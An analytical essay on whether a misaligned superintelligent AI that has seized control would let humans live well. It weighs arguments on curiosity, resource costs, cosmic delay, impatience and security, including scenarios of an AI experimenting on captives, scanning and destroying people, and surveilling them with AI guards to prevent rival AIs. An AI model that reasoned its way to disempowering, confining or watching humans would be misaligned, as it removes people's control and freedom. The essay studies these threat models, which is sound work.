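Soares suspected that the real disagreement was over whether human-style respect for others' preferences is especially simple or natural. If it is, AIs could arrive at it by many routes, but if it is only one of a great many ways of caring about others, AIs that care about humans would mostly do so in some other way.

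A commenter under *But why would the AI kill us?* gave what may be the best reason to think such restraint is simple. The commenter expected AIs trained on human culture to learn to respect the boundaries of beings that matter morally. Such an AI would leave humans alone because they were already there, even if it didn't like them or want more of them, and would do the same for octopus people. The commenter also thought this respect could survive as the AI built more powerful successors, because it would design their goals not to violate its own principles. If that is right, the AI might show most of the restraint that community, movement and privacy require, though perhaps only in a virtual world in a tiny corner of existence. People could still use their freedom against one another, as in the supplement's simulation.

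But Soares thinks humans are not pseudokind in the sense that Christiano's argument requires. He guesses that humans who met a young alien species would teach it the meaning of friendship before they would simply fulfil its desires. If so, human behaviour is evidence for a mixture of kindness and interference, and an AI's interference would follow its own tastes. One reader of the exchange said they would first ask whether they would appreciate aliens doing the same to them, which is another human habit that an AI might or might not have.

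Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI need not learn every human value separately. In principle, they say, developers could build one that aims at whatever humans are trying to do, without listing those aims or permanently fixing how much each one matters. The right form of concern would then seem to depend less on many separate values all happening to come out right. But they think that "humanity" and "what those creatures are trying to do" each contain many judgements that an AI could get wrong, and that present training methods are too indirect to get them right. They also put more weight on whether humans could correct an AI after discovering a mistake, which would be impossible after a takeover.

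Neither side gives a careful estimate. Soares said he wasn't sure he was more than 90% confident in his view. That conflicts less than it seems with Christiano's minimum of roughly 50%, because Christiano's figure covers any kind of caring, while Soares mainly doubts that AIs would care in the right way. If half of all misaligned AIs cared a little, the share that let people live well for that reason would be 5% if a tenth of those AIs cared in a way people would want, and 45% if nine-tenths did.

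## Whether humans kept as a source of information would be left to live naturally

An AI that didn't care about people might still keep them alive to find something out. The best-known supporter of this idea is Elon Musk, who started the AI company xAI in 2023. Scott Alexander quotes his original version in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). Musk wanted to make an AI as curious and truth-seeking as possible, and thought it would favour people because "humanity is just much more interesting than not". He considered Earth more interesting than Mars for the same reason. He preferred this to programming an AI with morality, because somebody would have to decide whose morality to use.

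Musk offers this as a safety plan, but he doesn't expect people to stay in charge of an AI far more intelligent than they are. His plan therefore also describes an AI that is in charge of people and keeps them because they interest it.

### Musk's argument in 2026

Musk gave a fuller version on the Dwarkesh Podcast in February 2026. He said that an AI that wants to understand the universe has to exist and be curious, and that one thing it would be curious about is where humanity will go. He argued that killing everyone would gain it very little, perhaps a few more robots or solar cells like those it already had, and that it would "lose the information associated with humanity". He called this a matter of probability, not certainty.

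Musk's argument resembles Christiano's, which says that sparing people takes so few resources that even weak kindness would be enough, but Musk relies on curiosity instead. Patel objected that humans also try to understand the universe but haven't expanded the range of chimpanzees. Musk answered that humans could have exterminated chimpanzees but have set up protected zones for them. Patel then said that people may be more interesting than rocks but less interesting than whatever an AI could turn them into. Musk replied that variety matters as well as quantity, and that more copies of the same robot would add little. But an AI could also build a million different kinds of robot, as Patel pointed out, and leave humans on Earth as one more kind. Musk's argument would then explain why people survived, but they would be only one of a great many things the AI found interesting.

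Musk hopes for more than that, and said he would encourage Grok, xAI's model, to expand human consciousness. He also said he wants people to be "along for the ride". The blogger thezvi, in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Elon Musk*, got the impression that Musk isn't very concerned about whether humans survive, as long as the AIs are conscious and intelligent.

Musk repeated the curiosity argument in an interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson, recorded in August and aired on 20 October, according to HK01's *馬斯克料超級AI難受控 智慧達人類百萬倍 如黑猩猩難指揮人類*. In Huxiu's abridged Chinese translation, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he suggests that a curious AI would see human civilisation as a valuable specimen of evolution and would probably treat people as humans treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve, marking the boundary and leaving them to breed and run their own affairs. In an older interview, quoted in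 Axios' *Elon Musk*, he had used the same animals as a warning, saying that humans, once they became much smarter than other primates, pushed them into "a very small habitat".

People in such a reserve would have community, children and plenty to do. They could move about within its boundary, but they would have no privacy and probably no protection from one another. In an interview with Tablet magazine, released on 1 December, Musk compared the alliances and wars of nations to the quarrels of chimpanzee tribes. According to Huxiu's translation of the interview, *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), he said that people watching chimpanzees attack each other and make up just take notes.

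Musk's guess about aliens in the Tablet interview fits badly with his argument about curiosity. He suggested that advanced aliens might not have visited because they find human civilisation too primitive. ifeng's *马斯克称超级智能将远超人类，人类或沦为“黑猩猩部落* (2026) reports that he compared them to people on a ship who pass an island of chimpanzees, glance at it and sail on. If aliens could find humans that uninteresting, so could an AI a million times more capable than people. An AI that had taken over the Earth might also have other uses for the planet.

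### Why an observer might leave people alone

Musk argues mainly that a curious AI would want humanity to exist and develop. The conclusion that people would live freely also depends on the premise that some facts about them can be observed only while they do. For example, an AI can't learn how people choose their friends if it chooses for them, or how many children they want if it arranges the births. On this view, even an AI that didn't care about people would have a practical reason to leave them the freedom that a good life requires.

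People who know they are being watched may also behave differently, which gives the AI a reason to hide. People might then feel that they had privacy without having any, as in Tegmark's "Protector God" scenario.

Natural life includes famine, war and the deaths of infants. An AI that wants an undisturbed record has a reason not to send food during a famine, just as someone filming wildlife may decide not to rescue a calf from lions. It could leave people all the freedom they ever had without guaranteeing them enough to live on.

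The AI would also have to decide which way of life is natural. People have lived as foragers, peasants and office workers, and an AI interested in human nature might regard everything since farming as a distortion. It could then take away cities and medicine to get better data. People who remembered a takeover would also not behave as they did before it. To study people who didn't know an AI was keeping them, it would have to erase memories or raise children without telling them.

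An AI that observed humans without ever interfering might still not need many of them. To estimate what share of humanity would make a certain choice, to within one percentage point at 95% confidence, it would need a random sample of about 1.96² × 0.25 ÷ 0.01², or roughly 9,600 people, whether it drew them from a million or from eight billion. Questions about whole societies require more people, because each society counts as a single observation. But a thousand separate communities of 5,000 people would still contain only five million, less than a thousandth of everyone now alive. Large populations can produce things that small ones can't, such as very rare talents or a worldwide economy, and an AI interested in those would have a reason to keep billions.

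### Experiments on people

Watching people live naturally is a poor way to find out what causes what. If happy people are healthier, happiness may improve health, health may improve happiness, or wealth may improve both. An experimenter separates these possibilities by changing one thing for a randomly chosen group and leaving everyone else as they were.

Alexander thinks Musk's plan fails here, and points out that scientists' curiosity about fruit flies usually harms the flies. A maximally curious AI might find suffering more interesting than flourishing. It might find both interesting, and let half of humanity flourish while the other half suffered as a control group. Or it might keep people in tanks and prod them to see how they reacted.

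Some experiments would require people to live fairly freely. An AI that wanted to know how towns respond to losing a road would need real towns, and would close the road in half of them. Most people in that study would live normally most of the time, but the AI could next take away anything they enjoyed. An AI that kept humans for information would therefore have reasons both to leave them alone and to interfere, and how much it interfered would depend on what it wanted to know.

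Humans study other animals both in the wild and in captivity. Field biologists watch chimpanzees in forests, while laboratories keep mice in cages, where an experimenter can hold food, light and company constant and vary one thing. But captivity can distort the results. A mouse that grew up in a clean box with little to do may respond to a drug or a stress differently from one that grew up in a barn, so the experimenter may draw the wrong conclusion about mice in general. The risk of such distortion is probably the best argument for expecting a curious AI to keep people in natural conditions.

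The fact that cages can spoil research results gives an AI less reason to leave humans free than it first appears to. A researcher who discovers the problem can add whatever the cage lacks, such as company or ordinary germs, without letting the animals out. For many questions about the body, what is missing may have nothing to do with freedom, and an AI could find out what matters by occasionally comparing its captives with a few free communities. Laboratories also use cages partly to save space and money. An AI would have plenty of both, so it would have less need for cages, but it would also have no animal research laws to obey.

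### When the interest runs out

Alexander writes that scientists have occasionally built colonies of very happy, well-adjusted rats to see what would happen, then gone back to tests such as measuring how long a rat will struggle before it drowns. He expects an AI to lose interest in flourishing people in the same way, and says it might prefer to replace them with sentient lizard-people after studying them for a thousand years.

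Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, part of the online supplement to their book, that exploring is worthwhile only while there is something useful left to learn. They imagine a superintelligence that wants to eat the tastiest possible cheesecake and has a billion galaxies to work with. It might use up one galaxy over a million years trying every plausible recipe. Once it expected almost no improvement from further trials, it would turn the other galaxies into the best cheesecake it had found and never experiment again.

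For statistical questions about people, each additional person also adds less information. To make the estimate in the earlier example ten times more precise, the AI would need a hundred times as many people. History keeps producing new events, so Musk could reply that his question, where humanity will go, is different. But an AI may stop caring about new events once it can predict them well enough, or once they resemble old ones.

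The AI might also simulate human events instead of keeping real people. Alexander suggests that it could dissect a few thousand humans, learn the basic principles and then run simulations. The simulated people could be as crude as the residents of the computer game SimCity, who have little more than preferences about traffic. He predicts that a maximally curious superintelligence would scan everyone, vaporise the originals because they were inconvenient, learn what it could from simulations and then take the Earth apart to build a particle accelerator.

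If the AI could simulate people accurately, simulations would give it better information than observing people living naturally or experimenting on them in captivity. It could simulate the same village twice, changing only whether one child falls ill, and attribute every later difference to the illness. With living people, it could only compare villages that were already different.

But the AI would need some real people to check its simulations against until the simulations were accurate. Alexander doesn't know whether the simulated people would be conscious, and thinks the AI wouldn't care. If they were detailed enough to be conscious, some might live freely in simulated villages, while others might go through the same plague thousands of times.

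### Whether free people produce truths

Yudkowsky and Soares think that an AI that cared about truth above all else would kill everyone because, as they write in *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, "happy, healthy, free humans are not a particularly efficient use of resources" for finding truths. This does not directly contradict Musk, who compares humanity with the few extra robots an AI could make from the same matter, while Yudkowsky and Soares compare it with the most productive thing the AI could do with that matter.

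Musk may have the stronger argument about whether people would survive. Earth is a tiny part of what such an AI could reach, and if the AI spent the last billionth of its resources on one more telescope, it might learn almost nothing new. It could learn more from a planet of humans. But Yudkowsky and Soares have the stronger case about how the AI would use that planet. For Musk to be right that people would be left free, the AI would have to learn more from them than from captives or simulations, and he gives little reason to think it would.

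Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that a superintelligence would be curious the way humans are. People enjoy finding things out and value knowledge for its own sake. An AI could instead calculate the *value of information*, which is how much knowing something would improve its decisions. Such an AI would poke at an odd patch of ground because odd patches have sometimes hidden useful things, and it would feel nothing about the result. They think that even an AI that began with a drive like curiosity might replace it with this calculation, though they allow that language models may come to value some kinds of exploration for their own sake, as humans did.

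An AI that studied people only to use the results would have its strongest reason to do so while it was still taking over, and its interest would fall sharply once they could no longer affect it. As an invented example, suppose there is a 10% chance that people are planning sabotage that would destroy 100 units of the AI's resources, and that guarding against it would use 5. Without more information, the AI should guard against it, because the expected loss is 10 units. If it could find out for certain whether sabotage was coming, it would guard only when it was, using 0.5 units on average, so the information is worth 4.5. After a takeover, the chance of sabotage might be one in ten thousand. The expected loss would then be only 0.01 units, so the AI wouldn't guard against it, and finding out for certain would be worth less than 0.01.

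Even an AI that valued knowledge for its own sake might be interested in the wrong things. Alexander points out that developers reward behaviour that looks curious without knowing which idea of curiosity the AI has learned. An AI that wants to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore during training, but might later empty the solar system so that nothing remained unknown. One that was curious only about things that already exist might forbid people to have children. An AI that measured interest by mathematical complexity might prefer random noise to people.

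He also imagines an AI that decides the most complex thing about humans is how their fingerprints form. It might grow a trillion fingers in vats and feed people sludge because it found their food culture boring. Musk's plan would have worked in the sense that the AI would find humans fascinating, but it wouldn't be interested in the parts of human life that people care about.

Experience with Grok suggests that developers can't yet choose such interests precisely. Yudkowsky and Soares recount that xAI instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated, and that Grok called itself "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic accusations. The episode concerned a chatbot's answers, not the aims of a superintelligence, but it shows that an instruction about truth can produce behavior quite different from what the instruction asked for.

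### Whether an AI would need new human writing

Language models learn from text that people wrote, so people might remain useful as writers. Some researchers worry about *model collapse*, in which models trained on the output of earlier models lose variety and accuracy over generations. If an AI could avoid this only by training on new human writing, it would have a reason to let people go on living varied lives, since captives would write mainly about captivity.

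However, the text that people wrote before a takeover would still exist, and an AI could reuse it to train every later model. It would need living writers only to learn what had happened to people since then.

Models also learn from more than text. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Patel said that most of the computing power for training now goes into having models solve problems and automatically checking whether they succeeded. Musk expected future models to learn by testing designs and discoveries against the laws of physics, which he called the one thing an AI can't fool. An AI capable of taking over the world could presumably run its own experiments. It might still want to read novels, but it probably wouldn't need them to stay intelligent.

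### Records, goods for trade and spare parts

The strongest support for Musk's point about lost information is that killing everyone can't be undone, and an AI can't be sure what it will want to know in a million years. A cautious AI might therefore keep humanity in case it turned out to matter. But it could meet that need with brain scans, genomes and a record of the world people lived in. Living people are a poor archive because they forget things, their cultures change, and any information in their brains that hasn't been copied is lost when they die. An AI that wanted to preserve humanity as it was on the day of the takeover would do better to scan everyone that day.

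The same is true if it hopes to sell humans to aliens, unless the buyer cares how they live. A buyer who only wanted to know what humans were like could take the scans. Since the AI might not meet a buyer for millions of years, it could store the scans until it learned what the buyer wanted. If the buyer asked for living humans, the AI could perhaps make some. The people scanned would experience nothing while in storage and might never wake up, and those who regard uploading as death would say that the AI had saved nobody.

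A buyer might worry that the AI had edited the scans, and so want evidence of what the original humans were like. But after a million years under the AI's control, a living population would hardly be better evidence than the scans.

Musk mentions another use for people that would require much more freedom. In the Tablet interview, according to ifeng, he said that nobody has yet shown digital superintelligence to be reliable, whereas humans have proved reliable in the conditions on Earth. He therefore wants humanity to serve as a safety net for civilisation. An AI that agreed would need people who could farm, repair machines, teach their children and govern themselves without its help, because a population that relied on it for food would die soon after it failed. It would therefore have a practical reason not to do this work for them. But the AI could also store spare copies of itself, which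 it might trust more than people who could manage without it.

### Which questions need free people

Free communities would be most useful for learning what people do together over generations when nobody directs them, such as how a religion begins or how a language splits. An AI couldn't answer these questions by studying isolated captives, and it might need a long time to learn to simulate whole societies well. It could still close the communities' borders, watch everything they do and let people starve.

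Captives would be enough for studying how a body or mind responds to one change at a time, such as a drug, a lack of sleep or years of solitude. Freedom would mostly interfere with such studies, because free people eat what they like and leave when they want to. Once it had good records, the AI would not need living people to study anatomy, heredity, human history or most of what an alien buyer might want to know.

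Free communities would also become less useful the longer an AI studied them, since everything it learned would help it simulate them. An AI that wanted to see real people, and not merely know about them, might still keep these communities long after it had nothing left to learn, as a birdwatcher may prefer a live bird to a perfect recording. But it would then be keeping people because it valued them, and how well they lived would depend on what it liked about them.

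## How much more a good life costs than survival

Christiano, Greenblatt and Musk all argue that sparing people would take very little of a powerful AI's resources, but they are mainly talking about survival. A good life takes more, and how much more depends on whether one measures energy or time.

### Bodies, cities and sunlight

Yudkowsky (2024) points out in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* that a human body runs on about 100 watts. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) projects 8.2 billion people for July 2026, so their bodies together use about 820 billion watts.

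Modern life uses much more. The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at more than 600 exajoules (an exajoule is 10¹⁸ joules). Averaged over the year, that is about 19 trillion watts, or 2,300 watts per person. This is 23 times what a human body uses, although about two-thirds of the energy supplied ends up as waste heat.

The International Astronomical Union's *Resolution B3 on recommended nominal conversion constants* (2015) gives standard values of 3.828 × 10²⁶ watts for the Sun's total output and 1,361 watts for the sunlight falling on each square metre that faces it at the Earth's distance. The Earth catches as much light as a flat disc of the same radius, so it receives 1,361 × π × (6.378 × 10⁶)², or about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ watts.

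| Use | Watts | Share of the Sun's output |
|---|---|---|
| 8.2 billion bodies | 8.2 × 10¹¹ | 2 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| All present energy use | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 5 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Growing everyone's food under lamps | about 3 × 10¹⁴ | 9 × 10⁻¹³ |
| Sunlight reaching the Earth | 1.7 × 10¹⁷ | 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| The Sun's whole output | 3.8 × 10²⁶ | 1 |

Supporting people at present living standards takes 23 times as much energy as just keeping their bodies alive, but that is only 50 quadrillionths of the Sun's output. The Sun gives off as much energy in less than two millionths of a second as humanity uses in a year. Keeping the Earth sunlit takes about 9,000 times as much energy as humanity now uses, which is still only one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's output.

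The row for food rests on the rough assumption that crops capture 0.5% of the light they receive as food. At that rate, feeding everyone would take about 160 trillion watts of light, more than eight times what civilisation uses for everything else. On farms, the Sun supplies that light. In a sealed shelter, with lamps that turn half their electricity into light, an AI would have to supply about 330 trillion watts of electricity. Adding everything else people now use energy for would raise the total by only about 6%, so present living standards in such a shelter would take little more energy than subsistence. An AI might instead make food chemically, with much smaller losses. That would lower the total but increase the ratio between the energy needed for present living standards and for subsistence.

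### What needs the natural Earth

A built habitat could supply most of a good life with much less energy than the natural Earth receives. Suppose an AI gave each person 1,000 square metres in a single connected habitat. It would cover 8.2 million square kilometres, slightly less than Brazil. Lighting it as brightly as the average square metre of the Earth, which gets about 340 watts, would take 2.8 × 10¹⁵ watts, or about a sixtieth of the sunlight the Earth receives. People could travel for weeks inside it and visit anyone they liked. It could have workshops, universities, football leagues and houses with solid walls. It would also have room for children, although a growing population would need more of everything.

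Some projects depend on the Earth itself. A farmer may want to work her family's land, a pilgrim may want to reach a particular shrine, and a biologist may want to study a reef that nobody designed. A copy of the reef could be just as beautiful and still not be what the biologist wanted to study.

The natural Earth also gives people some independence. It supplies air, rain and soil without machines, so people there could go on living if the custodian lost interest in them. But the custodian would lose the control that comes with running a shelter, and might need more resources to guard itself against the people there.

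Concern for other animals could change which arrangement the AI prefers. A commenter on *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* pointed out that an AI might care about whales and chimpanzees as much as about humans. Protecting most humans would then seem to take far more resources, because the AI would also have to protect the other species and untangle the ecosystems they depend on. Greenblatt thought it natural for an AI to care more about humans, but accepted the point. An AI that did care about all these animals might find it simpler to leave the Earth alone than to build separate shelters for them.

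### Why a month may matter more than a star

Greenblatt thinks an AI's largest loss would come from delay rather than energy, because it would have to slow its industrial growth while it got people to safety. Because space is expanding, galaxies keep moving beyond the reach of anything leaving Earth, so an AI that sets out later can reach fewer of them.

Ord (2021), in *The Edges of Our Universe*, calculates how fast galaxies move out of reach. Something travelling at the speed of light could now reach about 20 billion galaxies, and a year's delay puts about three of them out of reach. The reachable volume shrinks by about one part in five billion over that year. This proportion hardly changes for slower travel, down to about 2% of the speed of light. The calculation assumes that the universe's expansion will keep accelerating, which the standard model of cosmology predicts but which is not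 settled.

Ord's rate is a useful check on Greenblatt's estimates because Ord was writing about the prospects of a spacefaring civilisation, not about AI takeover. Moving people into shelters would probably delay the AI by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. Leaving the Earth intact and doing more of the building in space would probably delay it by less than a year, and in any case by less than three. Greenblatt's figure for uploads is about a trillionth of all resources, which at Ord's rate corresponds to a delay of less than two days.

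| Arrangement | Delay | Share of the reachable universe lost |
|---|---|---|
| Uploads | Under two days | About 1 in a trillion |
| Shelters | Probably under a month | Under 1 in 60 billion |
| Natural Earth | Probably under a year | Under 1 in 5 billion |
| Natural Earth, slower case | Three years | About 1 in 1.7 billion |

All of these are below Greenblatt's limit of one billionth, though the last is not far below it. The figure for uploads may be too low. In the comments he says that an AI would have to round up and scan people before they died, which might take about as long as moving them into shelters. If so, uploading would save the AI very little. Storing the scans without running them would save even less, because running some uploads takes almost no resources on a cosmic scale. He counts uploads that never run as dead, but expects that an AI with any motive to run them would.

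The AI would lose far less by giving up the energy than through these delays. Ord estimates that the reachable universe produces about 4 × 10⁴⁶ watts of starlight, so the Sun's entire output is about one part in 10²⁰ of the total. A month's delay would take away roughly two billion times as much as the Sun's output. Greenblatt likewise considers it negligible to give people a whole star after a few decades, provided the AI is patient and does not especially want resources near the Earth.

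An AI that delayed its growth to save people would therefore have to give up little more to let them live well. Greenblatt imagines it expanding at full speed until it can build shelters, pausing while it moves people in, and then improving the shelters as it gains resources. People might spend a few years in crowded bunkers and later have more room than anyone has now. The AI would have to decide early on to spare the natural Earth, however, because if it had already boiled the oceans, it could only offer a reconstruction.

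Sparing the Earth could also deprive the AI of useful matter when it has the least. The Earth contains about half the mass of the four rocky planets. One commenter asked whether an AI would build its first interstellar probes from the Earth or begin on the Moon and then Mercury, and suspected that starting somewhere other than the Earth would cause delays that are harder to avoid. This is the main reason the estimates for shelters and for the natural Earth differ.

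An AI might also delay for its own reasons. Ord points out that a year's wait would be worth it if it made spacecraft faster, or the venture more likely to succeed, by one part in five billion. An AI that spent a year testing its probes could move people into shelters during that year and lose nothing extra. But this would only help people if the AI could test the probes without wrecking the planet.

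### Impatience and competition

These estimates assume an AI that cares about the distant future as much as the near future. Greenblatt mentions impatience as one reason weak concern for people might not be enough. Suppose an AI discounts the future at 5% a year, so it values a galaxy next year about 5% less than a galaxy now. A month's delay would then lose it about 0.4% of the value of everything it hoped to gain, some 240 million times the loss to a patient AI. Even at a discount rate of 0.0012% a year, a month's delay would lose it one part in a million of that value.

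Impatience would make some good lives less likely than others. If the AI discounted the future at 5% a year, it would lose nearly 5% of what it wanted by sparing the natural Earth for a year, but only 0.4% by spending a month on shelters, so people would probably lose the Earth first. Greenblatt adds that impatient AIs would care less about taking over, since much of the reward would come later, and would be more willing to make deals with humans.

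Competition can make even a patient AI hurry. Suppose two equally powerful AIs each double their industry every month and will divide the universe in proportion to their industry. If one pauses for a month to build shelters for people, it will have half as much industry as its rival and get a third of the universe instead of half. It would lose a third of its share by pausing alone, whereas each would lose one part in 60 billion if both paused. Each might care enough about people to agree to a shared pause but not enough to pause alone. The quality of people's lives would then depend on whether the AIs could trust each other.

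Once the race was over, the winner could improve the shelters with few resources, but until then people would have to live in whatever arrangement delayed the AIs least. Greenblatt estimated about a 20% chance that weak concern would not be enough because of impatience, competition or mistakes. A critic in the comments thought the opposite, that weak concern would fail unless something special about the AI made it effective.

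### A billionaire and $77

Yudkowsky disputes the argument that superintelligent AIs would leave the Earth alone because the Solar System is so big. An AI that surrounded the Sun with solar collectors would have to leave a gap for the Earth's sunlight, losing about 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ of the energy it could otherwise collect. He compares this to $77 out of the $170 billion that Bernard Arnault, the French luxury-goods magnate, then owned, and says Arnault will not send a stranger that much merely because he can easily afford it.

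Several readers objected that Arnault does give money away. One estimated his donations at around $100 million, which is about 0.06% of his fortune and more than a million times the share of the Sun's output that reaches Earth. Anyone who predicted that he would spare something for the less fortunate would have been right, but he chooses who receives it. According to another commenter, an earlier version of the comparison used Bill Gates and answered this objection by saying that Gates gives for his own purposes and won't give the money to *you*.

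Another reader noted that a billionaire has to refuse most requests because so many people might ask. Sending $77 to everyone on Earth would take about $630 billion, far more than Arnault has, while there is only one Earth to spare. A critic answered by imagining a far more advanced AI, which explains that if it gave humans a planet, all the generations of AI between them and itself would want one too and would have done more to deserve it. That reply is weaker if people are asking only to keep the planet they already live on, a request that another commenter expected the real Arnault to grant.

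Yudkowsky doubts that people could buy the Earth's sunlight from the AI, because they would have to make something from it that the AI valued more than whatever it could make from the same light. Although two countries can both gain from trade even if one is better at producing everything, he argues that this does not guarantee anyone a living. Horses could still pull carts after cars arrived, but their work was not always worth the cost of feeding them.

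Yudkowsky says he is using the comparison to refute the claim that the size of the Solar System would protect people from an AI that does not care about them. This is a narrower target than some critics supposed. He accepts that 800 billion watts would keep everyone's body running if an AI wanted that, but says that anyone who could make an AI want it would not need the Solar System to be large. He and Greenblatt therefore agree that keeping people alive would take very little of the Solar System's resources, but disagree about whether a misaligned AI would want to do it at all.

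### A slight preference is not a slight share

An AI that cares a little about people might not spend even a small share of its resources on them. The critic who compared people to apples, which a peach-lover never buys, thinks Greenblatt's argument relies on the unstated assumption that it would. A galaxy that slips out of reach may be a billionth of the total or less, but it still contains a hundred billion stars. An AI would give it up for the Earth only if its other desires were nearly satisfied or it had a strong taste for variety. Someone with a modest taste for variety might buy five kinds of fruit and never get to apples, their tenth favourite.

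The disagreement depends on how much an AI values extra resources when it already has many. Let *s* be the share of its resources that it spends on people, and let *w* be the weight it gives them relative to its own project, which we set at one billionth.

- Linear returns: value = (1 − *s*) + *ws*. The best choice is *s* = 0.
- Diminishing returns: value = ln(1 − *s*) + *w* ln *s*. The best choice is *s* = *w*/(1 + *w*), or about a billionth.

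An AI that cares about people a billionth as much as about its own project gives them nothing if returns are linear, because each unit of resources it moves to them loses it a full unit of value and gains it only a billionth of one. If returns are logarithmic (ln), the same AI gives people a billionth of all its resources. Doubling the resources for either purpose then always adds the same amount of value, weighted by how much the AI cares about that purpose, so the first resources for people do a great deal of good in the AI's eyes and take very little from its project.

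A billionth of the Sun's output alone would be 47 million watts for each person, about 20,000 times what people use now. An AI with such preferences would give people far more than survival requires. If *w* were a trillionth, each person would still get 47,000 watts, which is enough to grow their food under lamps and maintain present living standards. But the AI would then accept less than two days of delay, so it could be unwilling to wait long enough to save everyone, even if it would keep people in comfort forever.

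Greenblatt means a fixed share, not a weak preference between options, which he agrees the size of the universe could outweigh. He says he is not relying on diminishing returns or a taste for variety. He also concedes that an AI that cared only about the final arrangement of matter would not keep people, since they just happened to be using some of the matter when the AI arrived. But he doesn't find it obvious that all advanced minds would be like that, and humans often aren't.

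The critic replied that spending by shares fits humans, and minds made up of several competing parts, but poorly fits AIs trained by reinforcement learning, in which a system learns to get as much reward as it can. Another commenter thought that such indifference to scale would make an AI worse at many other tasks, so training would tend to remove it. A third said that because people take up so little, even a small chance of the right kind of caring is worth a great deal to them, but that this does not make such caring likely. An AI might instead consider each block of matter and always find a better use for it than supporting people.

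Keeping people comfortable could seem to an AI like a huge sacrifice or none at all, depending on whether it counts the computing operations it gives up or the share of Earth's mass it sets aside. One commenter allowed each person 100 times their body weight in equipment, or 8,000 kilograms. If an AI could instead turn that matter into the best computer that physics might permit, it would give up about 10³⁹ operations for each second the person lived. The commenter estimated that all existing computers would need three billion years to perform that many. Yet the equipment for everyone alive would come to only about a hundred-billionth of Earth's mass.

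An AI with linear preferences could still keep people alive if it valued humanity's survival as a whole. Suppose it would give up ten galaxies for that survival but does not care whether people have company. It would accept losing three galaxies to a year's delay if that kept people alive, but it would also house them separately to save one watt. It might look for a substitute for people that took fewer resources. A reader of *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* suggested that a fake might satisfy an AI that wanted humans around, as a plush toy can satisfy someone who wants a pet.

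An AI could also want unlimited resources for its own project but only limited resources for people's welfare. Yudkowsky argues that if training gives an AI a hundred odd preferences, at least one of them can probably always use a little more energy, which is enough to make the AI want the whole Sun. The others might be easier to satisfy. Such an AI would improve people's lives until a further improvement mattered less to it than spending the same energy on its project, and it would stop at the same point however much energy it had. It might stop once everyone was warm and fed, or only after it had built them a habitat the size of Brazil.

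## Security as the limit on movement and privacy

An AI that kept humans alive and had resources to spare might still refuse to let them live well because it thought free people were dangerous. Humans built that AI, and they could try to build another superintelligence. The new one could be a real threat, though humans alone might stand no chance against an AI that had already defeated every army. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares gives the risk of a second superintelligence as one reason an AI indifferent to people would get rid of them.

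An AI may have as much reason to fear other AIs as people do. Salib (2026) argues in *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* that most AIs able to improve themselves would have very good reasons not to, because the improved version would threaten the original just as smarter-than-human AI threatens humans. An AI that feared a successor it had designed itself would presumably be even more afraid of an AI designed by the humans it had defeated.

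### What people would need to build a rival

People would need computing power above all. Training a leading AI model today takes data centres full of specialised chips, which a custodian could easily find and forbid while leaving people free to do almost everything else. But a human brain runs on about 20 watts. A commenter on Soares's post outlined an argument that anyone who could match this efficiency could run a million minds as able as the mathematician John von Neumann for about $1,000 an hour. Together they would use 20 million watts, about a millionth of the power that people use now. A custodian worried about this would have to find the equivalent of one factory among all the factories in the world, or stop people from learning how to build it.

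The custodian might therefore restrict science and industry as well as computing. Research on learning and the brain would be an obvious target, and it might also restrict optics, chemistry and precise machine tools because chip-making depends on them. Travel would let people bring together parts and specialists, or steal the custodian's own hardware. Private communication would let them plan this in secret. Nearly everyone who travels or talks in private does so for other reasons, but a custodian that couldn't tell who was dangerous might restrict everybody.

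### Whether watching people is harder than removing them

Soares thinks taking people apart would be much easier than watching them. A monitoring system would have to detect and stop every attempt to build a rival while people tried to outwit it. "Why leave clever antagonists at your rear?" he asks. His post is about an AI that doesn't care about people at all, which would kill them for even a trivial benefit.

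Christiano replied that even a moderately advanced civilisation could use much less than a trillionth of its resources to reduce the chance of humanity seriously inconveniencing it to much less than one in a billion. He didn't show how he reached these figures, but another participant suggested giving each person several superintelligent AI guards. The guards would be copies of systems the AI used everywhere else, and they could also run people's habitat and its machinery.

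The participant thought the guards would need little energy compared with the people they guarded. If each person had five guards, and each ran on 20 watts as a brain does, the five would use as much energy as the person's body. Even if they needed a thousand times more, guards for everyone alive would take only two trillionths of the Sun's output.

The guards' reliability is harder to estimate. If each of the five independently had a 1% chance of missing a plot, all five would miss it once in ten billion times. But if they were identical copies, a trick that fooled one might fool them all, and the chance could stay at 1%. Christiano's figure therefore seems more reliable as an estimate of the resources monitoring would take than of the risk that would remain.

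### When risk outweighs a slight concern

A simple model shows why that remaining risk matters. Let everything the custodian controls be worth 1 to it, and let human freedom be worth *r*. Freedom adds a probability *p* that the custodian loses everything, and monitoring free people costs it *m*. By refusing freedom, the custodian keeps a value of 1. By allowing it, the custodian can expect (1 − *p*)(1 + *r* − *m*), which is almost exactly 1 + *r* − *p* − *m* when all three quantities are tiny. It therefore allows freedom only if:

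*r* > *p* + *m*

Suppose freedom is worth a billionth to the custodian, and take Christiano's limits of a billionth for the risk and a trillionth for the monitoring. Then *p* + *m* is 1.001 billionths, slightly more than *r*, so the custodian refuses. Monitoring takes up only a thousandth of freedom's value, but the risk alone equals all of it. An AI willing to leave the Earth its sunlight might therefore still not allow people a private workshop.

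However, Christiano said "much less" than a billionth, and a risk of a tenth of a billionth would be low enough for this custodian to allow freedom. He was also estimating the chance that humans would *seriously inconvenience* a civilisation, which could mean taking much less than everything it has. If a rival AI took only 1% of what the custodian controlled, the expected loss would be a hundred times smaller.

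| Value of freedom | Chance of a rival | Share lost to the rival | Expected loss plus monitoring | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billionth | 1 in a billion | Everything | 1.001 billionths | Refuse |
| 1 billionth | 1 in 10 billion | Everything | 0.101 billionths | Allow |
| 1 billionth | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.011 billionths | Allow |
| 1 trillionth | 1 in a billion | 1% | 0.011 billionths | Refuse |

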